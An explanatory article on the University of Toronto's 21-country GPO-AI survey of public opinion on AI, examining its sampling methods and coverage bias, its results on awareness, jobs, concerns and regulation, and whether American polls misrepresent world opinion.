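# The Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI) survey and what cross-national polls tell AI policymakers

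## How the survey was done and what its design can show

The Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence survey (GPO-AI) covers what 23,882 people in 21 countries know about artificial intelligence (AI), whether they welcome it, what worries them about it and who they think should regulate it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society and the Policy, Elections and Representation Lab (PEARL), both at the University of Toronto, ran the survey in October and November 2023, about a year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. They published their report in 2024.

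Much of the research on public attitudes to AI comes from a few rich countries. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, concentrated on the United States and the United Kingdom and described the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, as "starkly underrepresented" in AI surveys. GPO-AI included Kenya, Pakistan and Indonesia as well as the United States and Germany, so it is used to argue that polls of Americans are a poor guide to what the world thinks about AI. How well it supports that argument depends partly on who answered and how the researchers found them.

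Peter Loewen, a political scientist who then directed Toronto's Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy, led the project. He has since become a dean at Cornell University, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly compendium of AI data that carried the first GPO-AI results that April, lists eight co-authors: Blake Lee-Whiting, Maggie Arai, Isaac Gazendam, Thomas Bergeron, Thomas Galipeau, Hugh Needham, Lee Slinger and Sofiya Yusypovych. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI/PEARL joint project explores global public opinion on AI* (2024) describes the aim as gaining insight into public perceptions and attitudes, with chapters planned on ChatGPT, justice, consumer behaviour and employment. Loewen studies how politicians can make better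 decisions and how governments can respond to disruptive technology, and his team presented the survey as something that could inform policy.

### The sample

The team surveyed more than 1,000 people in each country, using 12 languages overall. The regional grouping below follows the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*.

| Region | Countries |
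|---|---|
| North America | Canada, Mexico, United States |
| South America | Argentina, Brazil, Chile |
| Europe | France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Spain, United Kingdom |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan |
| Oceania | Australia |

The institute points out that the surveyed countries hold more than half of the world's population, but the 23,882 respondents are not a representative sample of it. A third of the national samples come from Europe and two come from Africa, and no country in the Middle East or Central Asia took part.

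The list of countries suggests that the survey was offered in English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Italian, Polish, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian. If it used all ten, at most two other languages were available for people in India, Pakistan and Kenya who do not read English. Even if those two were Hindi and Urdu, the survey would have left out people who read only Tamil, Bengali or Swahili.

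Within each country the researchers used a census-targeted sample, which means they recruited respondents to match the census on traits such as age and sex but did not draw them at random from the population. Pollsters using this method usually work out from the census how many women over 60, say, a sample of 1,000 should contain, and accept volunteers until they fill that quota. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster writes to addresses picked at random from a postal list. Both samples can contain the right number of women over 60, but the census-targeted sample includes only those whom the recruiter could find and who agreed to take part, and their views may differ from those of other women over 60.

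The institute's public summaries and the method note in Stanford's report leave out four details that would help a reader judge the results: the survey mode (online, by telephone or in person), the company that supplied the respondents, the weighting (counting some answers more heavily to correct an unbalanced sample) and the exact wording of the questions. They also don't list the traits that the team matched to the census.

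The missing wording makes one figure ambiguous. The institute reported that 53% of ChatGPT users used it daily or weekly, while Stanford HAI published the same result as a share of everyone who had heard of ChatGPT. Since 40% of respondents used ChatGPT and 63% had heard of it, the share of all respondents using it at least weekly would be about 21% on the institute's reading and about 33% on Stanford's. The institute's reading is probably right, because the answer options in Stanford's chart run from "daily" to "rarely", with no "never".

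Such gaps are common. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 academic papers that contained public surveys about AI. Ten did not report where they recruited participants, 38 reported no testing of the materials before fieldwork, and only nine included materials such as the questionnaire or interview guide. Fourteen described their samples as representative of the census or the nation. The reviewers thought the word "representative" often gave an illusion of rigour. GPO-AI is much larger than most of these studies, whose median sample was 607 people, but a larger sample reduces only random sampling error.

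### Sampling error

That error is the luck of the draw. Suppose that a share *p* of a country's people would answer yes to a question, and that a pollster picks *n* of them at random. Each answer is a draw with variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent draws has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In about 95 of every 100 such polls, the result will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true share. This distance is the margin of error:

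margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With a sample of 1,000 people and an opinion held by half the country, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or about ±3 percentage points. It narrows to ±2.5 points when the true share is 20% or 80%. Pollsters routinely quote the ±3 figure. For example, *Public Perception of AI* (Seth, 2024), a paper on a ten-country survey from the manufacturer 3M, gave it for the 1,000 adults in each country.

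A comparison between two countries has sampling error from both samples. The variances add, so the margin of error for the gap is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.044, or about ±4.4 points. If 52% of Italians and 49% of Poles held some view, that gap would not be good evidence that the two publics differed. Rankings need even more caution because they compare many pairs of countries. Twenty-one countries form 210 pairs, and if opinion were identical everywhere, about ten of those pairs would still show a gap of more than 4.4 points by chance.

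Both calculations hold only for random draws. When people volunteer, the *p* in the formula is the share among people who would volunteer, which may differ from the share in the country. The margin of error then describes how much the result would vary if the pollster repeated the same recruitment, but not how much volunteers differ from everyone else.

The simple formula can understate the margin of error even for a probability sample. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recruits its US panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses. For one survey of 3,605 panel members, it reported a margin of ±1.9 points, where the formula gives ±1.6. Pew had deliberately interviewed extra Jewish, Muslim and Asian respondents and then weighted them back to their share of the population, which reduces precision. The survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,700. GPO-AI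 used census targets and did not disclose its weights, so ±3 points for each country is best read as a minimum.

### People out of reach

Coverage bias arises when the people a survey cannot reach think differently from those it can. Its size follows from simple averaging. The true national figure is a mixture of the reached and the unreached, each counted by its share of the population. Subtracting that mixture from the figure for the reached alone leaves:

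coverage bias = share not reached × (figure among the reached − figure among the unreached)

In a hypothetical country, a poll can reach only half the population. Of the people it can reach, 80% have heard of some AI product, compared with 50% of the rest. The true figure is 65%, but the poll will show 80%, overstating awareness by 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. In a second country with the same 30-point difference, but where the poll misses only 5% of the population, the overstatement is 1.5 points. The measured gap between the two countries is therefore wrong by 13.5 points, about three times the margin of error for such a comparison. More interviews would not reduce the bias. If all 23,882 of GPO-AI's respondents were in the first country, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.6 points, but the poll would still overstate awareness by 15 points.

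This is a practical problem for GPO-AI if the team recruited its respondents online. Panels of internet users are a common way to survey 1,000 people in each of many countries within a few weeks. The polling company Ipsos (2024) did this for Google in 17 countries between 19 October and 6 November 2023, during GPO-AI's fieldwork. It used online panels and "river sampling", which means inviting people through links on sites they are visiting. Such methods miss few working-age adults in Germany or Japan, but large parts of the population in Kenya, Pakistan and India were not online in 2023, and those who were tended to be younger, more urban and better educated. Those three countries and Indonesia had the highest awareness of ChatGPT in GPO-AI. The difference may be real, since these countries have young populations and widespread interest in technology, but an online sample would also produce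 it.

Census targets remove part of the bias. Matching on age corrects for differences that arise because internet users are younger, but not for differences between, say, a 60-year-old Kenyan with broadband and a neighbour of the same age without it. Targets for education and for urban or rural residence would remove more of the bias, but it is unclear from the public summaries whether GPO-AI had them.

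In measuring attitudes, online polls probably err towards optimism. Figures reproduced by Stanford HAI from a separate Ipsos survey of 31 countries, conducted in May and June 2023, show that 60% of people with higher education expected AI to improve the time it takes them to get things done, compared with 46% of those with the least education. If half of a country were offline and 14 points less optimistic than the online half, an online poll would overstate this kind of optimism by 7 points. The real difference could well be larger, because even the less educated people in an online survey use the internet.

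Other pollsters have tried to reach the people online panels miss. For the United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), the firm GeoPoll interviewed about 1,000 people per country between November 2024 and January 2025, mainly by telephone. In some countries GeoPoll dialled random numbers and then applied quotas for age, gender and education. For Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, interviewers spoke to respondents face to face in India, Kenya and Indonesia, so that survey is a useful check on coverage. But telephone polls miss people without a phone, and some respondents give a live interviewer the answer that sounds respectable.

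A survey meant to represent a whole country can still misrepresent a minority. Tahaei and colleagues cite nominally representative British health surveys in which one set of results put the smoking rate of Bangladeshi women at 1% and another put it at 6%, with no such discrepancy for the white majority. A sample of about 1,000 people per country, as in GPO-AI, includes few members of any small group, so its national averages should not be used as evidence of minorities' views.

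### Translation and habits of answering

A survey in 12 languages also has to ask everyone the same question, but words such as "concerned", "trust" or "fair" have no exact equivalents across languages. A slightly stronger or weaker translation can move a result by several points even when opinions don't differ.

Tahaei and colleagues ran into the problem in a small pilot survey, which asked people in Australia, Chile, Israel, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about the benefits and risks of AI. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for survey participants, and kept 282 responses. They excluded six for failed attention checks and twelve that appeared to have been written by an AI system or copied from the internet. When they reviewed the draft with people who knew the countries concerned, they learned that a question asking for "stories" about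 AI could, in Japan, suggest either factual events or gossip. The pilot accepted only fluent English speakers, which avoided translation but limited the sample in Chile to people who could discuss AI in a foreign language. The researchers concede that they could have advertised the pilot as spanning six continents, even though it had only about 50 people from each. They did not examine GPO-AI's translations, so their evidence does not show that those were poor, but it does show how easily a question that seems clear to the people who wrote it can change meaning abroad. This is why the absence of a published account of GPO-AI's translation and testing matters.

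Response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question, such as agreeing readily or avoiding the ends of a scale. Where it varies between cultures, it can be mistaken for a difference of opinion, even if the translation is perfect. The 31-country Ipsos survey allows a rough test, because respondents were asked separately whether AI products made them excited and whether they made them nervous. In Thailand, 80% agreed that AI products made them excited and 57% that they made them nervous, compared with 43% and 46% in Germany. Thais were more likely than Germans to agree with each statement, which is what a readiness to agree would produce, although people can be excited and nervous at once.

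If that readiness adds the same number of points to both answers, subtracting one from the other cancels it. Excitement is 23 points higher than nervousness in Thailand, but 3 points lower in Germany and 27 points lower in the United States, where 36% were excited and 63% nervous. A response style of this simple kind therefore cannot explain the remaining 50-point gap between Thais and Americans.

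A similar habit may affect GPO-AI's results on specific worries. The survey recorded concern about 11 possible harms, from job losses to invasions of privacy. Adding up each country's percentages in Stanford HAI's chart gives an average of 4.6 concerns per respondent in South Africa, 3.5 in the United States and 3.0 in China. South Africans may be more worried about AI than the Chinese, or they may be quicker to name a concern. Comparing how countries rank the harms is therefore safer than comparing their percentages, because a general readiness to express concern raises all 11 percentages together.

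## What people in 21 countries said

The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that in late 2023, 73% of GPO-AI respondents felt they understood what AI is. Only 30% already knew of deepfakes, which are images, recordings and videos fabricated or altered with AI. These and the overall figures below are averages that weight the 21 countries about equally.

The 73% measures confidence, since respondents rated themselves. Confidence tends to shrink when a question becomes more specific. According to Stanford HAI's charts of an Ipsos survey of 31 countries from earlier that year, 67% claimed a good understanding of AI, but only 51% said they knew which types of products and services use it. National differences in self-ratings are even harder to interpret. In the same Ipsos survey, 84% of Indonesians and 43% of Japanese claimed a good understanding, but it seems unlikely that Indonesians knew twice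 as much. The deepfake figure has a different weakness, because "deepfake" is a technical English word and someone may have watched a faked video of a politician without ever having heard the term.

### General opinion

The institute also reported that 50% of respondents supported the development of AI. That number probably comes from a question about people's overall opinion of AI, with five answers from "very positive" to "very negative". Voronoi's *Global AI Survey*, an article from a chart-sharing app run by the publisher Visual Capitalist, breaks those answers down by country. On average, 16% were very positive and 34% fairly positive, also 50% in total. Another 31% were neutral and 18% negative. If this is the same question, "support for development" overstates the result, because a person can think well of AI and still want companies to develop it more slowly.

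Kenya and India were the most favourable countries. In Kenya 75% were positive about AI and 11% negative, and in India 74% were positive and 12% negative. In China 66% were positive and only 3% negative. The gap between positive and negative answers was therefore almost the same in India (62 points) and China (63 points), but opinion was much more intense in India, where 43% were very positive and 13% neutral, compared with 18% and 30% in China.

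The institute names France, Canada and the United Kingdom among the countries with the most negative views. Even so, positive answers outnumbered negative ones in 19 of the 21 countries, and negative answers led by only one point in the other two, well within sampling error. Voronoi says most people in developed countries are neutral, but its own data show a neutral share of 44% in Japan and 40% in Germany and Poland.

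### Jobs and self-driving cars

The researchers asked people whether a computer or machine would replace their own job within ten years. On average, 15% answered "definitely yes" and 39% "probably yes", according to Voronoi's *Will AI Replace Jobs?* The combined share was lowest in Germany (34%) and Canada (36%) and highest in India (75%) and Indonesia (76%).

The article's title mentions AI, but the question covered any computer or machine, so a worker who expected to lose a job to a self-service checkout could also say yes. The published answers add up to about 100% without a "don't know", so undecided people either had to pick a side or were left out of the percentages. Ipsos asked a narrower question in its 31 countries, whether AI would replace people's current jobs within five years, and 36% thought it likely while 8% didn't know. GPO-AI asked about a longer period and any computer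 or machine, which could easily explain its higher figure of 54%.

Respondents were much more wary of self-driving cars than of AI in general. Only 25% would trust the cars "a lot" or "a great deal", while 44% would trust them a little and 31% not at all. In Kenya, three-quarters of people viewed AI positively, but only 31% would trust the cars "a lot" or "a great deal". A favourable opinion of AI is therefore weak evidence that people will accept a particular use of it.

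Trust in self-driving cars was highest in China, at 55%, followed by India at 51%, and lowest in Poland, at 11%. These figures come from the table in Voronoi's *Which Countries Trust Self-Driving Cars the Most?*, whose text gives 60% for China. The article also counts Brazil among the most trusting countries. Brazil does rank high on the share who answered "a great deal" (9%), but it falls behind Mexico, Kenya, Indonesia and Argentina when "a lot" is included.

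Countries where more people expected a machine to take their job also tended to have more people who trusted self-driving cars. The correlation across the 21 countries was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The correlation between expecting to be replaced and being concerned about AI's impact on jobs was only 0.46. In China, 70% expected a machine to replace them but 39% were concerned about jobs. In Canada, 36% expected to be replaced and 49% were concerned. People who expect to be replaced may simply believe that the technology works, and some may welcome it. But a tendency to agree with survey statements would also raise both expectation and trust, and a pattern among countries may not hold among individuals within them.

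The survey also covered AI in healthcare, education, justice and immigration, and in everyday decisions about clothing, travel, groceries, dating and money. The institute's public summary lists these subjects but gives no results for them.

### What worried people

Of the 11 worries on the survey's list, misuse and the impact on jobs were the most common, each shared by an average of 49% of respondents. The table, based on Stanford HAI's chart, gives the average for all 21 countries and the results for four of them.

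| Concern | Average | India | Kenya | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for nefarious purposes | 49% | 34% | 34% | 44% | 57% |
| Impact on jobs | 49% | 48% | 54% | 43% | 42% |
| Violation of citizens' privacy | 45% | 35% | 34% | 43% | 44% |
| Dehumanisation of services | 41% | 28% | 37% | 51% | 40% |
| Lack of transparency in decisions | 34% | 36% | 36% | 30% | 33% |
| Impact on education | 33% | 41% | 47% | 28% | 27% |
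| Ethical implications | 30% | 32% | 33% | 22% | 27% |
| Accuracy of results and analysis | 28% | 39% | 43% | 23% | 24% |
| Uneven access to AI | 26% | 29% | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| Bias and discrimination | 24% | 29% | 28% | 17% | 22% |
| Own ability to use AI | 22% | 36% | 33% | 19% | 16% |

People in some countries named more concerns of every kind, so the order within each country is more informative than the percentages. In India, Kenya and Pakistan, the top three concerns were jobs, education and the accuracy of AI's results, in that order. Indians were slightly more likely to worry about their own ability to use AI than about its misuse. Germans ranked misuse first, by 13 points, and their own ability to use AI last. The French worried most about the dehumanisation of services, which was among the lowest concerns in China (22%) and Pakistan (21%).

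An average can hide differences between countries. Misuse tied for first place in the average across the 21 countries but came seventh in India. If the governments of India, Kenya and Pakistan set their priorities by the average, they would give education and accuracy too little weight.

None of the 11 items on the list mentioned humans losing control of AI, so the ranking cannot show how that worry compared with the others. "Misuse" is broad enough to include fraud, propaganda and weapons, which may be one reason so many people chose it. Few respondents knew of deepfakes, so many of those who chose "misuse" probably did not have them in mind.

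### Who should regulate AI

Respondents gave seemingly contradictory answers about regulation. They were divided over who should regulate AI, but the institute reports that technology companies were the preferred choice. When asked directly, only 21% said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

As the institute describes them, one question asks people to compare possible regulators and the other asks them to judge only one. Both results can be true. Suppose 30% of people choose companies from a list of five possible regulators and no other option gets more than 25%. Companies are then the preferred regulator, although 70% chose someone else. Some of those who picked companies may distrust them but distrust their own government even more. If 30% of respondents picked companies and only 21% trusted them to regulate themselves, at least 9% must have picked them without that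 trust.

The wording also differs in that "self-regulate" draws attention to the companies' conflict of interest. A person who wants technology companies to regulate AI may instead be thinking of their expertise, and may imagine engineers writing safety standards that someone else enforces. But if companies were the regulator, they would be regulating themselves, so the two questions describe much the same arrangement. The low support for it when it was plainly called self-regulation suggests that the preference for companies was shallow. The 21% figure is the better guide to how the public would receive a policy of letting the industry regulate itself, although the remaining 79% may include people who were unsure as well as those who said no.

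Despite the preference for companies, many people will accept a public regulator when a pollster asks about one directly. In 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% had at least some trust, and a median of 32% did not. Trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. The gap between 55% and 21% does not measure how much more people trust governments than companies, because "at least some trust" is an easier test than a plain yes and Pew surveyed different countries two years after GPO-AI.

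### ChatGPT and the meaning of "globally"

On average, 63% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT, ranging from 43% in Poland to 81% in Kenya and 82% in India. Usage averaged 40%. People used it most for their job (33%) and for education (28%), and 22% used it as an alternative to Google.

The institute interpreted the frequency figures as showing that 53% of ChatGPT users used it at least weekly. The share was 75% in India, 73% in China and 37% in Portugal. The Chinese figure is odd because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. Those respondents may have used workarounds, which would make them unusually keen users, or they may have been thinking of Chinese chatbots.

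The 63% awareness figure illustrates what "global" means in this survey. It is an average that gives each of the 21 countries equal weight (the national figures add up to 1,321, and 1,321/21 = 62.9). Portugal, with about 10 million people, therefore counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion, although Stanford HAI writes of the concerns of "global citizens".

To describe the average person instead of the average country, each national figure has to count in proportion to population:

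population-weighted average = sum of (population × national figure) / total population

Weighting countries by the United Nations' 2023 population estimates, instead of equally, raises India's share of the average from about 5% to 30%. Average awareness of ChatGPT rises to 68%. The whole increase is due to India, because the population-weighted average of the other 20 countries is just under 63%. For some questions, the choice of average matters much more.

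| Result | Each country counts equally | Each country counts by population |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 63% | 68% |
| Expected a machine to replace their job within ten years | 54% | 66% |
| Would trust self-driving cars a lot or a great deal | 25% | 41% |

The same interviews could thus produce a headline that a quarter of people strongly trust self-driving cars or that two-fifths do. Most of the difference comes from India and China, which had the highest trust and together hold 59% of the surveyed countries' population.

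Weighting by population answers the more natural question, but it relies heavily on the Indian and Chinese samples. If the Indian sample overstates something by 10 points, the equal-weight average rises by about half a point and the population-weighted average by three. There is good reason to suspect that the Indian sample overstates awareness of AI. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, India and Kenya were the only two where fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI. Pew interviewed people face to face in both countries. It also found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to have heard a lot about AI.

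Coverage bias in GPO-AI's Indian and Kenyan samples is the more likely explanation for the gap of more than 30 points. Some people may know ChatGPT by name without knowing the term "artificial intelligence", but that can hardly explain so large a gap, especially as Pew asked two years later. If 50% of people in India actually knew of ChatGPT in 2023, the population-weighted average for the 21 countries would fall from 68% to 59%, below the equal-weight figure it was meant to correct.

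## Whether American polls misrepresent world opinion

People use GPO-AI to argue that those who debate how the world should govern AI may mistake American opinion for world opinion. They reason that Americans make up about 4% of the world's population and are gloomier about AI than most other publics, yet pollsters question them more often than almost anyone else.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute does not make this argument in its public summary, which only describes attitudes to AI as "varying, diverse and region-specific". Loewen came closer to making it after his move to Cornell. According to a digest of Cornell Chronicle's *Optimism about AI lowest in US, says A&S dean*, he found that people in wealthier democracies were more concerned about AI than people in developing countries, and less hopeful that it would make people's jobs easier. This finding is about opinion rather than polling.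 The argument against American polls is an inference from the data, and it combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that Americans are unusually negative about AI, that they worry about different things from other people, and that policymakers rely on American polls.

### How negative Americans are

The institute lists the United States, France, Canada and the United Kingdom among the countries with the most negative views in GPO-AI. Ipsos got a similar result a few months earlier from its online survey of 22,816 adults in 31 countries. In the charts Stanford HAI reproduced, 37% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, the lowest share, tied with France. The figure in Indonesia was 78%.

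Ipsos has since repeated the survey every year under the name AI Monitor. Stanford AI Index's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide share of respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks at 59% in 2025, up from 55% a year earlier. According to the previous edition of the index, the 2024 share was 39% in the United States and 83% in China.

Coverage bias could affect all of these results. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey is a good test of this because it used national samples and covered 17 of GPO-AI's 21 countries. Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries and face to face in ten, and used panels recruited by probability sampling in Australia and the United States. It asked 28,333 adults outside the United States and 5,023 Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

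Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Across the 25 countries, the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%. Using the American figure as an estimate for each of the other 24 countries would have overstated concern by 16 points on average, with no error in Italy, which also stood at 50%, and an error of 34 points in South Korea. The differences between the United States and Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%) were within sampling error. Americans were therefore at the negative end of the range, along with Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks.

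The latest of these polls, which GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, has a similar result for the United States. The British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse, and Nigeria had the highest net share who thought it would make society better. The article ranks the countries but doesn't give their percentages or explain how Public First recruited its respondents, so it is weaker evidence than Pew's tables.

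The surveys agree about the United States and Canada. They agree much less about some other countries.

| Country | GPO-AI, 2023 | Ipsos, 2023: more benefits than drawbacks | Pew, 2025: more concerned than excited | Public First, 2026: effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Among the most negative | 37% | 50% | Most negative, with Canada |
| Canada | Among the most negative | 38% | 45% | Most negative, with the US |
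| France | Among the most negative | 37% | 35% | Among the most negative |
| United Kingdom | Among the most negative | 46% | 39% | Among the most negative |
| Brazil | Among the most "very positive" | 64% | 48% | Among the most positive |
| India | Among the most positive | 65% | 19% | Among the most positive |

Brazil is the strangest case. Voronoi's *How 21 Countries View Artificial Intelligence* lists Brazil, India and Kenya as the countries where the most people were "very positive" in GPO-AI, but in Pew's survey Brazilians were nearly as concerned as Americans. The surveys asked different questions, and a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel uneasy about its spread through daily life. The samples also differ, because Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face. The published figures do not show how much each difference affected the results.

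American opinion has been steady since GPO-AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in the summer of 2023. Concern had risen to that level from 38% in December 2022, before GPO-AI's fieldwork, so the survey's age is not a strong reason to doubt where it places the United States.

### Rich and poor countries

People often summarise these surveys by saying that rich countries fear AI, the United States most of all, and poor ones welcome it. The best-known evidence for this is probably the survey summarised in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey used online panels to reach more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI,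 compared with 39% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies also reported more training in AI and a better understanding of it.

Pew's data show almost no such divide. On average, 36% of people in the 16 high-income countries and 32% in the nine middle-income ones were mainly concerned, and about 16% in both groups were mainly excited. Part of the gap in concern comes from people who gave no answer, who made up 26% of the sample in India and 20% in Nigeria and Turkey. Among people who answered, the average share who were mainly concerned was 37% in the high-income countries and 35% in the middle-income ones. Kenyans (31%) and Indonesians (32%), who were among the most positive respondents in GPO-AI, were slightly more likely than Germans (29%) or Japanese (28%) to be mainly concerned.

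The wording of Pew's question may hide some of the divide, since 42% of people in the median country chose "equally concerned and excited". But GPO-AI may exaggerate it, since coverage bias probably inflated awareness of AI in its Kenyan and Indian samples. Americans, by contrast, appeared less aware in GPO-AI, where only 55% had heard of ChatGPT, the fourth-lowest figure among the 21 countries, than in Pew's survey, where 95% had heard at least a little about AI.

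The reversal holds across the 17 countries that both surveys cover. Countries where fewer people had heard of AI in Pew's data tended to have more people who had heard of ChatGPT in GPO-AI's, with a correlation of −0.81. Some of this could come from respondents who say yes too readily, but coverage bias is the simplest explanation. It would affect attitudes as well as awareness, because Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. GPO-AI therefore probably somewhat overstates enthusiasm in Kenya and India, and the gap between those countries and the United States.

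*Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020), an older University of Oxford analysis, supports the same conclusion. It used interviews that Gallup conducted in 142 countries in 2019. In Latin America, 49% of people expected AI to be mostly harmful over the next 20 years, about the same as the 47% in North America. If national wealth determined how worried people were, Latin Americans should have been far less worried than North Americans. The interviews took place three years before ChatGPT, when most people could only have judged AI by reputation, so they are a poor guide to opinion today. But Pew's figures for Brazil (48%) and Argentina (39%) suggest that Latin American concern did not disappear afterwards.

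Public opinion also differs among wealthy countries. In October 2023, when GPO-AI's fieldwork began, the polling firm Deltapoll interviewed between 1,090 and 1,164 adults online in each of nine rich countries for the British government. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports that the largest group of respondents in each of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan thought AI had more risks than benefits. In Italy, Singapore and South Korea, the largest group thought the opposite.

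In Ipsos's 2023 data, the six countries where the most people said that AI products made them nervous were Australia (69%), Great Britain (65%), Canada, New Zealand and the United States (all 63%) and Ireland (62%), compared with 46% in Germany and 23% in Japan. Americans look typical of the rich English-speaking countries on this measure, so a poll of Americans would have been a fair guide to opinion in Canada but a bad one to opinion in Japan.

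### What Americans worry about

GPO-AI gives little evidence that Americans fear different things from people elsewhere, at least when the US is compared with the average country. If they did, American polls would point policymakers to the wrong problems.

| Concern | United States | 21-country average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for nefarious purposes | 43% | 49% | −6 |
| Impact on jobs | 43% | 49% | −6 |
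| Violation of citizens' privacy | 43% | 45% | −2 |
| Dehumanisation of services | 39% | 41% | −2 |
| Lack of transparency in decisions | 32% | 34% | −2 |
| Ethical implications | 32% | 30% | +2 |
| Accuracy of results and analysis | 30% | 28% | +2 |
| Impact on education | 27% | 33% | −6 |
| Bias and discrimination | 26% | 24% | +2 |
| Uneven access to AI | 19% | 26% | −7 |
| Own ability to use AI | 19% | 22% | −3 |

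Americans were less likely than average to name eight of the 11 worries. They were more likely to name the other three, but only by two points, which is within sampling error. They named 3.5 worries each, compared with an average of 3.8, which placed the United States 15th of the 21 countries. People in South Africa, Portugal, Chile, Argentina and Indonesia named the most worries, so Loewen's finding of more concern in wealthy democracies does not hold on this measure.

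Americans named fewer worries than average even though they were among the most negative publics. A checklist shows how many kinds of worry a person has, not how strong they are, so someone who ticks only "jobs" may be more alarmed than someone who ticks six boxes. Americans also expected less benefit from AI. In 2023, Ipsos asked whether AI would improve six areas of life, and Americans were 7 to 11 points below the 31-country average on every one. Only 21% thought AI would improve the job market, compared with 32% overall. These low expectations may explain much of American negativity, although Americans were also 11 points more likely than average to say that AI products made them nervous.

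Americans ranked their worries about AI in much the same order as people elsewhere did on average. The correlation between the American percentages for the 11 worries and the average percentages is 0.94. The correlation between the United States and individual countries is 0.91 for Germany and 0.82 for China, but only 0.68 for Indonesia, 0.45 for Kenya, 0.35 for Pakistan and 0.27 for India. An American poll would not have shown how highly people in Kenya, Pakistan and India ranked education and accuracy.

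GPO-AI did not ask about fear of losing control of AI, but other surveys suggest that this fear is common outside the United States too. In nearly all of the nine countries in the British government's survey, more than half of respondents worried about humans losing control of AI, and similar majorities worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. Loss of control was also among the most common fears in Public First's 2026 poll, along with job losses and misuse.

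### Where opinion on regulation differs

American polls are a reasonable guide to world opinion on some questions about regulation. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a July 2023 poll in which 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. GPO-AI likewise found low trust in self-regulation across its 21 countries. In the British government's survey of nine countries, support for independent safety testing ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the United Kingdom and Singapore, so the American result matched the majority view in the other eight.

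In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Trust was lower only in Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan. Canada and Australia are two of the countries most like the United States, and their publics were about as concerned about AI as Americans were, but 64% of Canadians and 65% of Australians trusted their own countries to regulate it. The American figures alone could therefore mislead a reader into assuming that a public worried about AI will also doubt its government's ability to control it.

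Americans' trust also differs by party. Among Republicans and Republican-leaning respondents, 54% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning respondents. Donald Trump, a Republican, was president when Pew asked, and Pew found that trust was linked to support for the governing parties in many other countries too. The American figure may therefore partly reflect opinions of the current administration, and it could change after an election even if views of AI did not.

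Surveys of Americans cannot show whether people abroad trust the United States to regulate AI. Across the 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted it to do so effectively, ranging from 21% in France to 79% in Nigeria. The median was 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. These figures matter to anyone who hopes that other countries will accept American AI rules.

### Whether policymakers rely on American polls

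GPO-AI's published results contain no evidence about what policymakers read. Testing this claim would require a different kind of study, such as interviews with officials or a count of the surveys cited in consultations and parliamentary debates.

Policymakers have sometimes looked beyond American polls. The British government commissioned its nine-country survey for the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies that it hosted in November 2023, and published the results a few days beforehand. But the nine countries were all rich, and none was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. A delegate who relied on that survey would not have treated American opinion as world opinion, but could still have treated opinion in rich countries that way.

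Multi-country data were available well before then. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) reported a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries on six continents. *Mixture of amazement at the potential of this technology and concern* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2021) covered more than 17,000 people in 15 countries. Most of the researchers worked for Google, which also commissioned the 17-country Ipsos survey of 2023. Stanford HAI's 2024 index, whose intended readers include policymakers, gave 13 pages to multi-country surveys and then two to American ones.

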